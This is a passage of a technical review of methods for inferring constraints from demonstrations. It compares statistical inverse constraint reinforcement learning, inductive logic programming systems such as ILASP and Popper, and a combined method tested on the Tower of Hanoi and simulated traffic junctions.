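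| Highway, distance | ≥ 20 m | 33% | 19% | 41% | 31% |

The variational method, which the developers devised themselves, uses a network that returns a probability distribution over g for each state-action pair. This extends the Bayesian approach to continuous states. The learner has to satisfy all the constraints sampled from these distributions, which makes it cautious where there is little evidence. The method did best overall, but no method was consistently ahead.

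A low violation rate can also be a sign of failure at the task. On the highway, the penalty method broke the constraints least often, but its average rewards before a violation were −19.3 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for the variational method. When both constraints applied at once, the policies collected much less reward but broke the constraints about as often as before.

The developers also added random noise to the robots' movements. Performance generally did not drop until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for some methods, because it led them to infer stricter constraints.

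### The case for ordinary reward inference

Malik's method nests three problems. The innermost finds the best policy for a given cost and multiplier, the middle one sets the multiplier λ, and the outermost adjusts the cost function c. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the middle problem is unnecessary. The learner responds only to the combined reward r − λc, and λc is itself a cost function. In the room, a cost of 1 on red tiles with a multiplier of 2.5 has the same effect as a cost of 2.5 with no multiplier. The observer can therefore search for c alone:

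`max over c, min over π: J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)`

J is the expected total reward, π_E is the observed agent's policy and π is the learner's. The cost function should make the observed agent do as well as possible relative to a learner that is trying to match it. This is ordinary reward inference, except that r is already known and only the correction −c has to be learned. The two problems are equivalent if multiplying any allowed cost function by a positive number gives another allowed one. A cost of 1 − g fails this condition because it can't exceed 1, so Hugessen and colleagues use a network whose output has no upper limit.

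Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method on the benchmark's five robots, with five random seeds for each. Even the basic version generally violated the constraints less often than the benchmark's implementation of Malik's method, and it tended to collect more reward. A modified version improved the reward further, mainly through a penalty that keeps costs close to zero on the expert's state-action pairs. Earlier work had found that specialised constraint inference coped better with demonstrations that contained violations, but Hugessen and colleagues found no significant advantage in the half-cheetah task.

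These results don't isolate the effect of removing the multiplier, because Hugessen and colleagues also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the benchmark's. Their own version of Malik's method performed poorly with that algorithm. In two of the five environments, the confidence intervals overlapped for both reward and violations. They conclude that reward inference can compete with constraint inference, but don't claim that it is always better.

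A follow-up experiment suggests that the known reward matters more than the choice between the two methods. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a simulated car that must drive forwards in the right-hand lane. An automatic controller with access to the exact road layout supplied the demonstrations. When the reward was inferred from scratch, the car mostly kept to its lane but hardly moved. With a known reward for speed and a learned correction, it drove well. On the larger of two circuits, it spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a car with the speed reward alone. The learned policy also completed a few turns on a real robot without special preparation for the move from simulation.

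Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) responded to Hugessen and colleagues with a mathematical comparison in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They agree that learning a reward correction takes less data than inferring constraints. Their upper bound on the number of samples is 1/(1 − γ)² times as large for constraint inference, or 10,000 times when γ is 0.99. The actual difference may be much smaller, since both figures are upper bounds.

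Constraint inference needs more data because it must estimate whether each avoided action would have earned more than the agent's own choice. If so, the action must have a cost. Otherwise, the agent had no reason to take it even if it had no cost. In the room with an extra seven-step route over a blue tile, constraint inference gives costs to a and b and leaves blue at zero. A reward correction could give blue a bonus of up to 3, and R3 would still be optimal.

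Yue and colleagues argue that the extra data is worthwhile because the rewards in a new environment can outweigh a correction, just as they can outweigh any penalty. Hugessen and colleagues had already suggested removing the learned cost from the reward and enforcing it as a constraint, with a new multiplier for the new task. This objection therefore applies mainly to observers who leave the correction in the reward.

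### Results with human demonstrations in 2026

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), people controlled simulated robots from a keyboard to produce 40 safe demonstrations for each of four tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros used these demonstrations to compare their method, SafeQIL, with earlier ones.

They object to scoring a whole trajectory by the product of its steps' scores. If each of 100 steps scores 0.99, the product is only 0.37, so a learner may become too cautious to do the task. They also see the opposite risk, that a large reward will lead the learner to pass through states whose safety is uncertain.

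SafeQIL works one step at a time, using a network called a discriminator to estimate how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. In familiar states, the agent learns mainly from the task's reward. In unfamiliar ones, it receives a penalty, and the method limits the estimated value of its actions to roughly that of the closest demonstrated state. The agent can still learn to return from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one.

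The table shows the average safety cost per run, with the reward in brackets. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran Malik's method with two settings, and the table uses the setting with the lower cost for each task.

| Task | Human | No constraint | Malik's method | Variational method | Imitation only | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 (11.4) | 49 (27.5) | 43 (−0.5) | 63 (21.9) | 45 (7.2) | 34 (5.3) |
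| Circle within boundaries | 0 (24.3) | 392 (58.8) | 34 (8.2) | 5 (26.3) | 34 (11.9) | 29 (27.1) |
| Press buttons | 0 (14.1) | 299 (19.5) | 146 (−15.8) | 35 (−14.1) | 98 (0.1) | 70 (−3.8) |
| Push an object | 0 (7.5) | 245 (1.5) | 179 (1.2) | 56 (−9.1) | 88 (0.8) | 57 (−0.6) |

None of the methods matched the human demonstrators' cost of zero. SafeQIL had a lower cost than Malik's method on every task. The variational method had the lowest cost on three of the four, but its rewards on the last two tasks were very poor. Imitation alone, without inferring a constraint, had about the same cost as Malik's method on the first two tasks and a lower cost on the others, which somewhat supports Hugessen and colleagues' doubts about specialised methods.

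The differences between methods are uncertain because each result comes from only three random seeds. SafeQIL's cost on the button task, for example, was 70 with a standard deviation of 73. The gap between the learned policies and the people is clearer. With forty safe demonstrations, none of these methods learned to act safely on any of the four tasks.

### What a person can learn from a score

Malik's method returns a function that gives a score for any state and action. A person can use it to check a proposed action or compare two actions, but it doesn't give them an explicit rule. The ant's constraint was x ≥ −3, while the network that learns it from the full state and action has 121 inputs. Someone who plotted the score against x might see a sharp drop near −3, but they would first have to suspect that x mattered. SafeQIL provides even less to inspect, because it never infers an explicit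 constraint. Its discriminator only indicates how closely a state resembles the demonstrations.

The size of a learned cost is also hard to interpret. In Hugessen and colleagues' method, the cost function is equivalent to the one from constraint inference only up to a constant factor. A cost of 4 on a red tile can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward or with other costs.

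Even a perfectly learned constraint may forbid more than the thing the agent is trying to avoid. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver crossing a forest who must not hit a tree. A safe driver also never enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable, such as being very close to a tree at high speed. Forbidding these states as well leaves the set of best safe policies unchanged, so recordings of safe driving can't distinguish the two constraints. They prove that, under idealised conditions, constraint inference recovers the larger set of forbidden states, which engineers call a *backward reachable tube*. It is the continuous counterpart of the dead ends in Scobee and Sastry's grids.

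The larger set depends on the car as well as on the trees. A car travelling straight towards a tree at 20 m/s, with no room to steer, needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², and 50 metres if its brakes are half as strong. The learned constraint around the same tree therefore differs from car to car, and anyone who read the forbidden region as a map of the forest would think the tree was much larger than it is.

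## The logical position: the shortest rule that fits the behaviour

In the logical position, a constraint such as "keep off red tiles" is a general statement, so a program should learn it in that form instead of leaving a person to work it out from scores.

Cropper and Dumančić argue for ILP more broadly. Many statistical methods need large numbers of examples and may not generalise far beyond them. A neural network that has learned to add ten-digit numbers can also add twenty-digit numbers, but its accuracy falls sharply at a hundred digits. An ILP system can often learn from a few examples, sometimes from only one, which would suit an observer with three recordings of a robot. It can also use existing knowledge, so an engineer can write down which tiles are adjacent as facts instead of leaving the system to learn this from data. Learned rules are written in the same language as these facts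 and can become background knowledge for the next task.

Much of this efficiency comes from people choosing the predicates and restricting the form of the rules before learning starts, which leaves the system fewer rules to search.

### The learning task

An ILP task has four inputs: background knowledge B, a *language bias* that limits the rules the system may consider, *positive examples* that the learned rules must allow, and *negative examples* that they must exclude. The output is a *hypothesis* H, a set of rules.

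Observers usually write the language bias as *mode declarations*. These list the predicates that may appear in the head or body of a rule, how often each may appear, and the types of its arguments. For a task about family trees, Cropper and Dumančić suggest limiting `parent` to two uses, because a person has at most two parents.

*The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes a system that suits constraint inference because it can learn rules without a head. Many ILP systems can't, because they learn programs in Prolog, an older logic language. ILASP learns answer set programs, and *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) still calls it the state of the art for learning them. Each solution of such a program is called an *answer set* and describes one way things could be.

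An example for ILASP is a partial description of an answer set. It lists atoms that must be present and atoms that must be absent. It can also have a context, meaning extra facts that hold only for that example. A hypothesis is a solution if it meets three conditions:

1. H contains only rules that the language bias allows.
2. Each positive example matches at least one answer set of B and H combined.
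3. No negative example matches any answer set of B and H combined.

If an example has a context, ILASP adds it to B and H before checking for a match. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small case that fails condition 2 because the only answer set contains the atom q, but one positive example requires p without q.

Condition 2 works like a permission because it only requires a situation to be possible, while condition 3 works like a prohibition because it requires a situation to be impossible. If several hypotheses meet all three conditions, ILASP selects the shortest, measured by the number of *literals* (atoms or negated atoms).

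### Tile c against tile a

For the room with three routes, the background knowledge contains the colour and surface of each tile, plus one further rule:

`1 { at(a); at(b); at(c) } 1.`

This is a *choice rule*, and it puts the robot on exactly one of the three tiles. Without any other rules, there are three answer sets, one for each tile. The positive example is `at(c)`, since the robot has crossed c. The negative example is `at(a)`, which the observer must get from a source other than the three recordings.

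Suppose the language bias allows headless rules about a single tile T, with one or two literals drawn from `at`, `red`, `grey`, `wet` and `dry`. That gives 15 possible rules. The five rules with one literal all fail, because each removes every answer set. `:- red(T).`, for example, would forbid the existence of red tiles, and the room has two. Among the rules with two literals, only those that include `at(T)` can treat the three tiles differently:

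| Rule | Tile c (positive) | Tile a (negative) | Tile b (no example) | Fits both examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `:- at(T), red(T).` | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | yes |
| `:- at(T), wet(T).` | allowed | forbidden | allowed | yes |
| `:- at(T), grey(T).` | forbidden | allowed | allowed | no |
| `:- at(T), dry(T).` | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | no |

The red rule and the wet rule both fit and are equally short, so length gives no reason to prefer either. They disagree about b, which is red and dry, so a robot that learned the wet rule would take R2 and cross a tile that the first robot may have been avoiding. Labelling b would decide between the rules, because only the red rule fits if b is a negative example and only the wet rule fits if it is a positive one.

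The statistical position can break the tie, because a robot that avoided only wet tiles would usually take R2. The three recordings are about 50 times more probable under a ban on red tiles than under a ban on wet ones. The ILP solver cannot use this evidence, because its task contains no rewards or alternative routes.

The negative example is also essential. If the observer supplies only `at(c)`, the empty hypothesis meets all three conditions and is the shortest possible. A thousand more runs over c would not change the result. The greedy statistical method, by contrast, produced a ban on red from just three runs over c.

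### How ILASP finds the shortest hypothesis

ILASP turns the learning task itself into an answer set program and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Law and colleagues describe several versions of the system. The earliest, ILASP1, starts at length zero and works upwards:

1. Find every hypothesis of the current length that fits the positive examples but not all the negative ones.
2. Add a constraint to the solver's program that rules out each of these.
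3. Look for a hypothesis of the same length that fits the positive examples and is still available.
4. Return it if there is one. Otherwise, increase the length by one and repeat.

In the room, the empty hypothesis lets the robot stand on a, so ILASP1 rejects it. No hypothesis of length one allows c. Three rules of length two allow c but fail to exclude a. One of them is `:- red(T), grey(T).`, which has no effect because no tile is both colours. After rejecting these three, ILASP1 returns either the red rule or the wet one.

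A larger task can have a huge number of failed hypotheses, so ILASP2 takes one at a time, finds the reason it failed, and rules out every hypothesis that fails for the same reason. In the room, the reason would be that the robot can still stand on a, and all three useless rules would be ruled out in one step.

A later version, ILASP2i, reduces the number of examples that the solver has to handle. It starts with none, finds a hypothesis, looks for an example that the hypothesis gets wrong, and adds that example before searching again. Many examples in a real dataset make the same point, so a small subset is often enough. Law and colleagues report that this can be over a hundred times faster than ILASP2 on tasks with hundreds of examples. (ILASP3 extends the idea to examples that may be mislabelled.)

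### How Popper learns from failed hypotheses

Popper is an ILP system that Cropper and Morel (2020) introduced in *Learning programs by learning from failures*. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The system repeatedly generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples, and uses any failure to constrain the hypotheses it generates next.

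Popper only learns rules that have a head, so it can't return `:- at(T), red(T).` directly. The observer can instead ask it for a definition of `forbidden(T)`. This reverses the roles of the examples, since the definition must cover tile a but not tile c.

A hypothesis that covers c is too general. Adding rules can't make it cover fewer tiles, so Popper discards every hypothesis that contains the same rules plus others. A hypothesis that doesn't cover a is too specific. Adding conditions to its rules can't make it cover more tiles, so Popper discards those versions too. When a hypothesis covers none of the tiles it should, Popper usually also discards every larger hypothesis that includes it or a more specific version of it, because the included part would contribute nothing.

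With red, grey, wet and dry as the available properties, at most two properties in a rule and at most two rules in a hypothesis, there are 55 hypotheses. Suppose Popper first tries:

`forbidden(T) :- grey(T).`

This covers c and misses a, so it fails in both ways. No rule that mentions grey can help cover a, so Popper discards all 34 hypotheses that contain such a rule. If it then tries dry, which fails for the same reasons, only six hypotheses remain. The shortest are red alone and wet alone, so Popper is left with the same tie as ILASP.

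Short hypotheses are the most useful to refute. If Popper had started with "grey and dry", the failure would have eliminated only ten hypotheses. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) gives this as part of the reason Popper searches in order of size. Cropper and Morel also prove that, with this order, Popper returns a smallest solution if there is one within its limits, provided that every program it tests eventually stops running. The smallest solution can still be the wrong constraint.

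### Why the search grows so quickly

Cropper and Morel also give a formula for the largest possible number of hypotheses. For a single head predicate, such as `forbidden`, it has two steps:

`K = v^a × Σ C(p v^a, i), for i from 1 to m`

`number of hypotheses = Σ C(K, j), for j from 1 to n`

Here K is the number of possible rules and p is the number of predicates that may appear in a body. Each predicate has up to a arguments, and a rule has up to v different variables, so there are v^a ways to fill in a predicate's arguments. A body has at most m literals and a hypothesis has at most n rules. C(x, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from x.

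Applying the formula to hypotheses with up to two rules gives these figures:

| Predicates | Arguments each | Variables per rule | Literals in a body | Possible rules | Possible hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | up to 2 | 10 | 55 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | up to 2 | 210 | 22,155 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | up to 4 | 6,195 | 19 million |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | up to 4 | 389 million | 7.6 × 10^16 |

Adding predicates makes the search larger, but allowing longer rules and relations between objects makes it grow much faster. An observer would need the search in the last row to find a constraint such as "do not enter a tile next to an occupied one", which involves two tiles and the relation between them.

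Every version of ILASP in the 2020 paper starts by listing all the rules the language bias allows, so Law and colleagues identify the number of possible rules as ILASP's remaining bottleneck. They describe a faster system, FastLAS, which lists only a small subset of these rules that is certain to include a best solution, but it couldn't learn recursive rules at the time. Popper never lists the rules in advance, and Cropper and Morel tested it on tasks with about 10^6 and 10^16 possible rules.

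One remedy is a stricter language bias, which leaves fewer hypotheses to search. If the right hypothesis is still among them, the search should also make fewer errors. But the observer doesn't know the right hypothesis, so a strict bias may exclude it. Cropper and Dumančić consider this trade-off one of the main reasons why ILP is not more widely used.

### What happens when "red" is missing

If the vocabulary has only `grey`, `wet` and `dry`, without `red`, then with c as the positive example and a as the negative one, the wet rule is the only rule of two literals that fits. The tie has disappeared, so the result looks more certain than before, although the observer has no new evidence. The result is wrong if the robot is avoiding red.

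If the observer then adds b as a negative example, no rule fits, because the only recorded property of b is that it is dry, and c is also dry. ILASP finds no solution, and Popper would exhaust its search and return an empty program. This failure is more useful than a wrong rule, because it shows the observer that either the vocabulary or one of the examples needs attention.

A looser language bias would produce an answer. If rules may contain "not", this one fits:

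`:- at(T), not grey(T).`

In this room, this rule forbids the same tiles as a ban on red, but it would also forbid blue tiles in a room that had them, and nothing in the examples supports that.

If rules may name individual tiles, the solver can list them, as in `:- at(a).` and `:- at(b).`, even when `red` is available. With a as the only negative example, `:- at(a).` has one literal and the red rule has two, so the shortest hypothesis applies to no other tile. The list and the red rule are equally long for two red tiles, and the red rule is shorter for three or more. A preference for short hypotheses therefore favours general rules only if there are enough examples or the language bias rules out names.

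Law and colleagues show a similar effect with three coins. After a single toss of each coin, the shortest explanation is a list of the results. After a second round with different results, ILASP learns that every coin lands on either heads or tails. The first coin has come up heads both times, but the learned program still allows it to land on tails. ILASP does not use the number of heads in a row to decide whether tails is impossible, so an observer who becomes convinced that it is has to add this as a negative example.

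When Law and colleagues add the negative example, ILASP learns the fact `heads(c1).`, where c1 is the first coin. The constraint `:- tails(c1).` would have had the same effect, but their language bias didn't allow coin names in the body of a rule. The bias can therefore determine whether ILASP expresses a limit as a prohibition or as a fact about the world.

### Soft constraints as preferences

All the rules so far are hard constraints. Answer set programming also has *weak constraints*, which rank answer sets without removing any. These can't be learned from positive and negative examples, which only show which answer sets should exist, so ILASP learns them from *ordering examples*, which mark one answer set as better than another.

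Law and colleagues use the example of a traveller choosing between journeys. From these choices, ILASP learns three preferences, in order of priority: avoid walking through areas with a crime rating above 3 (on a scale from 0 to 5), take as few buses as possible, and walk as little as possible. A lower preference counts only when journeys tie on all the higher ones, so this traveller would take any number of buses to avoid one dangerous walk. This ordering is stricter than the soft constraints in the statistical position, where a large enough reward can justify any violation.

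Ordering examples could also help with the tie in the room. If the observer knows that R2 was available and the robot chose R3, R3 is better than R2. A weak constraint against red tiles explains this choice, but one against wet tiles doesn't, because neither route crosses wet tiles. But a preference for longer routes would explain it just as well, unless the observer leaves the number of steps out of the vocabulary.

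### Rules from the traces of trained agents

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, July 2026) applies ILASP to recorded runs of agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents worked in three simulated settings: a car crossing a busy junction, two robots delivering shelves in a warehouse, and a game in which two agents guard a location from a third.

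Veronese and colleagues turned each recorded state and action into a positive example. The context describes the state in predicates that they had chosen by hand, the chosen action must be present in the answer set, and all other actions must be absent. They used no negative examples and allowed only rules with a head. One of the rules from the warehouse is:

`right :- V1 >= 1; goal(east, V1); ego(g).`

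The semicolons here mean "and". The robot turns right when it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is at least one cell to the east.

Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules describe the agent by an *activation rate*, the share of the agent's actions that the rules also produce in the same state. They trained the warehouse robots in a grid of 11 by 10 cells with 32 shelves, extracted rules at several points during training, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The activation rate for the full set of rules rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end.

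The increase suggests that the robots' behaviour became more regular, but the final rules still failed to produce the robot's action most of the time. The measure also doesn't count the wrong actions that the rules produce alongside the right one, so rules that produced every action in every state would score 100 per cent.

The rules were most reliable for picking up and putting down shelves (loading), an action with a specific purpose. Turns and forward moves were harder to capture, partly because a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns. When Veronese and colleagues tested the same rules in larger or harder warehouses, the activation rate fell for every action, though it stayed fairly high for loading.

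This method learns regularities in an agent's behaviour, which need not reflect prohibitions. The warehouse robot turns towards the delivery point because deliveries earn reward, and an unconstrained robot would do the same. An even clearer example comes from the guarding game, where the attacking agent almost stopped moving up or down late in training, and the activation rate for those two actions dropped to zero. Veronese and colleagues explain that the two locations it might attack were usually almost level with each other, so sideways moves were more useful. An observer who inferred that moving up or down was forbidden would have been wrong.

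### Task rules from labelled demonstrations

*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, May 2026), a workshop paper, comes closer to learning what is permitted. It used Popper to learn how a simulated robot should build towers of blocks on a three-by-three grid of sites. The true rules fixed the order of materials (stone at the bottom, then brick, glass and wood) and the sites where towers could stand.

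Searching for all the rules at once would have been too slow, so Borys and Stepanova divided the task into three definitions: which material belongs at each level, what counts as a tower, and which sites are valid. After Popper learned one definition, they added it to the background knowledge for the next. One of the learned rules assigns stone to the lowest level:

`target_z(B,Z) :- material(B,M), stone(M), z1(Z).`

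Each demonstration was labelled correct or incorrect. Borys and Stepanova generated the correct ones from the true rules and made the incorrect ones by swapping blocks, choosing bad sites or adding blocks that didn't belong. They repeated the experiment ten times with different blocks. In the test tasks, the robot had to build a tower of four blocks after seeing only towers of two and three, and had to use sites that were blocked during training. The rule that wood goes on the fourth level never appeared in the demonstrations, so the researchers supplied it by hand.

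| Definition | Examples needed | Examples needed when chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Material for each level | 40 | 13 |
| What counts as a tower | 166 | 50 |
| Valid sites | 37 | 14 |
| Total | 243 | 77 |

With these numbers of examples, the learned rules matched the true ones and the robot completed every task. One demonstration can provide examples for more than one definition, so there were fewer demonstrations than examples. Learning and planning took a few seconds per task on an ordinary processor.

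The results support the claim that rules transfer well, since the tower definition worked for a height the robot had never seen. They are less favourable to the claim that ILP needs only a handful of examples, since Popper needed well over two hundred even with error-free data and a vocabulary designed for the task. Choosing the examples by hand reduced the number by about two-thirds, which suggests that it matters a great deal which cases the examples separate, as with tile b in the room.

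The learned rules define valid towers and valid sites rather than listing what the robot must avoid. They still act as constraints, because the planner rejects any construction that doesn't satisfy them. But a definition and a ban have different effects on unfamiliar cases. The rule `:- at(T), red(T).` allows a blue tile because it bans only red ones, whereas a definition of permitted tiles as grey ones would exclude it.

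Borys and Stepanova acknowledge that they had to provide the three definitions, the predicates, the encoding of the demonstrations and a separate language bias for each definition themselves. They also warn that Popper may not find a solution in a reasonable time if the task is too large. They gave Popper labelled violations, which an observer who only watches a well-behaved agent will not have.

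## The combined position: statistics supplies the negative examples and logic generalises them

An observer with only recordings of good behaviour can still work out which violations to expect, because the nominal model predicts what an agent without the constraint would do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) turns these predictions into negative examples for ILASP. A chapter of Baert's 2025 thesis describes the same method and experiments.

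The likelihood step gives ILASP the negative examples it needs, and ILASP turns the likelihood step's list of single state-action pairs into general rules.

### One round of the method

The observer supplies a nominal model, the recorded trajectories, background knowledge B and a language bias, and decides in advance how many rounds to run. Each round has six steps:

1. Calculate how an agent would behave in the nominal model under the constraints found so far.
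2. Find the state-action pair that this agent would use most often, among those that appear in no recording.
3. Add this pair to the list of forbidden pairs, together with any pairs that lead into dead ends.
4. Translate the recorded pairs into positive examples and the forbidden pairs into negative examples, then run ILASP to get a set of rules H.
5. Translate H back into state-action pairs and put every pair that it excludes on the forbidden list.
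6. Remove the forbidden pairs from the model.

Step 2 is the greedy choice that Scobee and Sastry derived from the likelihood, restricted to single pairs. (Baert ranks pairs by the expected number of visits, whereas Scobee and Sastry count only first encounters, so an action that an agent repeats, such as standing still, ranks higher here.)

Step 5 relies on answer sets. Each answer set of B describes one combination of state and action, and adding H removes some of them:

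`C = ψ⁻¹( AS(B) \ AS(B ∪ H) )`

C is the new list of forbidden pairs, AS(B) is the collection of answer sets of B, and the backslash means "except for". The function ψ translates a state-action pair into logical facts, and ψ⁻¹ translates those facts back into a pair. Someone has to write ψ for each environment.

Translating rules back into pairs lets the logical step help the likelihood step. If a rule forbids forty pairs, the likelihood step no longer has to find them individually and can look for a different kind of violation in the next round. But those forty pairs also return as negative examples, which every later hypothesis must exclude. The forbidden list can therefore only grow, and later rounds can't narrow a rule that is too broad.

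Baert also offers a simple reward to use when the true one is unknown, that gives 1 for arriving in a state where a recorded run ended and 0 otherwise. The observer then needs to know only that each run finished at its goal.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves three disks of different sizes from the left peg to the right one. The player may take only the top disk of a stack and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Baert's nominal model leaves out the size rule, and the recordings show play that follows both rules.

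Without the ban, an agent can finish in five moves instead of seven. It puts the small disk on the middle peg and the medium disk on top of it, moves the large disk to the right peg, and then moves the medium disk and then the small one onto the large disk. After the third move, the medium disk is still on the small one. An unconstrained agent is very likely to pass through this state, and no recording contains it, so the likelihood step picks it as the first constraint.

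Baert numbers the disks 0, 1 and 2 from largest to smallest and describes a state by the position of each disk. The background knowledge defines `on(D1,D2)` to mean that disk D1 is above disk D2 on the same peg. ILASP can build rules from this predicate and from comparisons between disk numbers.

The rule `:- on(V1,V2).` excludes the negative example, but it would ban stacking altogether, and the recordings start with a stack. Adding `V1 > V2` would ban smaller disks on larger ones, which the recordings also contain. One rule of two literals is left, and it is the one that Baert reports:

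`:- V1 < V2; on(V1,V2).`

A lower number means a larger disk, so no larger disk may be above a smaller one. Three disks can be arranged on three pegs in 60 ways, 33 of which break this rule. ILASP can forbid all 33 from a single negative example, while the likelihood step alone would have had to pick them one at a time.

Much of the generalisation came from the language bias. It includes no coordinates and no names for individual disks, so ILASP could not have produced a rule that forbade only this arrangement. Baert's choice of `on` and the comparisons left very few short rules to consider.

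### Red or wet?

In the room with three routes, ILASP needed a label for tile b to determine whether the ban was on red tiles or wet ones. The combined method can obtain that label without an observation of the robot crossing b.

Suppose the observer keeps the reward of −1 per step and the language bias allows properties but not tile names. In the first round, tile a is the most probable of the tiles that never appear in the recordings, so it becomes a negative example. ILASP then returns either the red rule or the wet rule.

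If ILASP returns the wet rule, b stays open. The model now predicts that the robot will take R2 on 73 per cent of its runs, but the recordings still show only R3. The likelihood step therefore picks b in the second round. With both a and b as negative examples, the wet rule fails because b is dry, leaving the red rule as the only short rule that fits.

This conclusion is reasonable, because a robot that avoided only wet tiles would take R3 three times in a row with probability 0.019. However, the method never calculates this probability. It picks the most probable missing pair in each round, however weak the evidence. It would label b the same way after a single recording of R3, although a robot free to cross b would take R3 on 27 per cent of its runs.

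If ILASP returns the red rule in the first round, b goes on the forbidden list immediately. The final rule is the same, but b is forbidden because of an arbitrary choice between two equally short rules, before the likelihood step reaches it. An observer who wants to know how well the recordings support the ban on b has to calculate the probability separately.

The evidence also depends on the reward. Under Baert's substitute reward, all three routes earn 1 if the run ends at the desk, so the model does not make shorter routes more likely. If a were closed, R2 and R3 would be equally likely, and the chance of seeing R3 three times would be one in eight instead of about one in fifty.

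### Learning the rules of two junctions

Baert's main experiments use the traffic simulator SUMO to model two junctions. Each is a five-by-five grid of cells with two roads crossing in the middle. In each cell, a car can move in one of four directions or stand still. One junction has traffic lights and two-way roads. The other has one-way roads, and drivers must give way to cars from the right. SUMO's own driving algorithms produced the recordings.

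The method induced seven rules for the priority junction and thirteen for the junction with lights. These are some of them:

| Junction | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Both | `:- not onRoad(V1) : dir(V1).` | Never be off the road |
| Priority | `:- carOnTheRight; not go(zero).` | If a car is on the right, stand still |
| Priority | `:- go(west).` | Never drive west |
| Lights | `:- go(north); onRoad(west).` | On the western road, do not turn north |
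| Lights | `:- beforeJunction(west); go(east); tls1.` | On the western approach, do not enter on red |

The traffic lights have two states, and the atom `tls1` stands for the one in which cars from the west and east have a red light.

The rules are easy to read, but some are less general than those a person would write. The junction with lights needs four red-light rules, one for each approach, because the vocabulary has no predicate for "the light facing the car is red". Eight more rules prevent cars from turning off the four roads. By contrast, the priority rule is a single line because Baert supplied the predicate `carOnTheRight`.

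The background knowledge for the junction with lights describes 25 cells, two states of the lights and five actions, which give 250 combinations. The thirteen rules forbid 196 of them. The off-road rule accounts for 160, the eight rules against turning off the road for another 32, and the four red-light rules for the remaining 4.

### How the errors depend on recordings and rounds

Baert varied the number of recorded trajectories up to 50 and averaged the results over 20 trials. The junction with lights had 4, 9 or 10 rounds, and the priority junction had 3, 4 or 5. To determine which pairs were really permitted, Baert collected 10,000 further trajectories from SUMO and counted a pair as permitted if it appeared at least once.

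With more recordings, the rules wrongly forbade fewer pairs. With more rounds, they forbade more pairs in total, so they missed fewer real violations but also ruled out more legal behaviour. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, Baert's has no stopping test. It adds a pair every round, whether or not any real constraints are left to find, so the observer has to choose the number of rounds without knowing the right answer.

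At the junction with lights, the number of missed violations first rose and then fell as recordings were added. Baert explains that rules learned from very few recordings are so broad that they cover the real violations by accident. A moderate number of recordings eliminates the broadest rules but is not yet enough to find the right ones.

Baert's example of an overly broad rule involves a car at a red light. If the light was green in every recording, no car ever had to wait, and the method could infer that a car may not be in front of a red light at all. ILASP's preference for short rules explains why. For the western approach, the two candidates are:

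`:- beforeJunction(west); tls1.`

`:- beforeJunction(west); go(east); tls1.`

The shorter rule is false, but it excludes the negative example of driving through a red light and contradicts none of the recordings. A single recording of a car waiting at the red light would eliminate it. The most useful recordings therefore show the agent acting legally in a situation where it could have committed a violation.

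The false red-light rule also forbids all five actions, including standing still, so a car that arrives just as the light changes has no legal move. An observer could detect this fault without more data. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), which also learns traffic norms from compliant drivers, uses an axiom called seriality. It requires that at least one move is always permitted, which would rule out the false rule. The paper also adds an expert-written rule for situations that never occur in the recordings.

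SUMO generated every legal trajectory with equal probability, so uncommon manoeuvres appeared as often as common ones. Recordings of real traffic would contain fewer uncommon manoeuvres, so an observer would probably need more recordings before false rules of this kind disappeared.

Baert's printed definition of accuracy divides the number of wrongly forbidden and wrongly permitted pairs by the total number of pairs, which gives an error rate. Baert treats high values as good, so the charts presumably show the share of correct classifications. The definition of the false positive rate is also doubtful. Baert defines it as a share of all state-action pairs. At the junction with lights, at most 54 of the 250 pairs could be wrongly forbidden, so this rate could not exceed about 0.22, but the chart's scale extends to 0.8. The rate shown is more likely a share of the permitted pairs.

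Even with the correct definition, accuracy is a poor guide to whether the method has learned the important rules. Without any of the four red-light rules, the rule set for the junction with lights would misclassify only 4 of the 250 pairs and so would still be 98.4 per cent accurate.

### Violations during training

Baert then gave the induced rules to new agents that learned to drive by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The rules removed forbidden actions from the agents' choices. One comparison agent had no prior knowledge, and another had only the pairs from the likelihood step, without ILASP's generalisation. The table gives the probability that an agent would break at least one rule, based on 400 trained agents.

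| Agent | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Priority, during training | Priority, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 0.32 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.0043 |
| With inferred pairs only | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.0036 |
| With induced rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents with rules also learned in far fewer episodes, and their performance varied less. The inferred pairs alone barely helped. Baert concludes that the induction step is important and that only the full method guarantees no violations, even during exploration.

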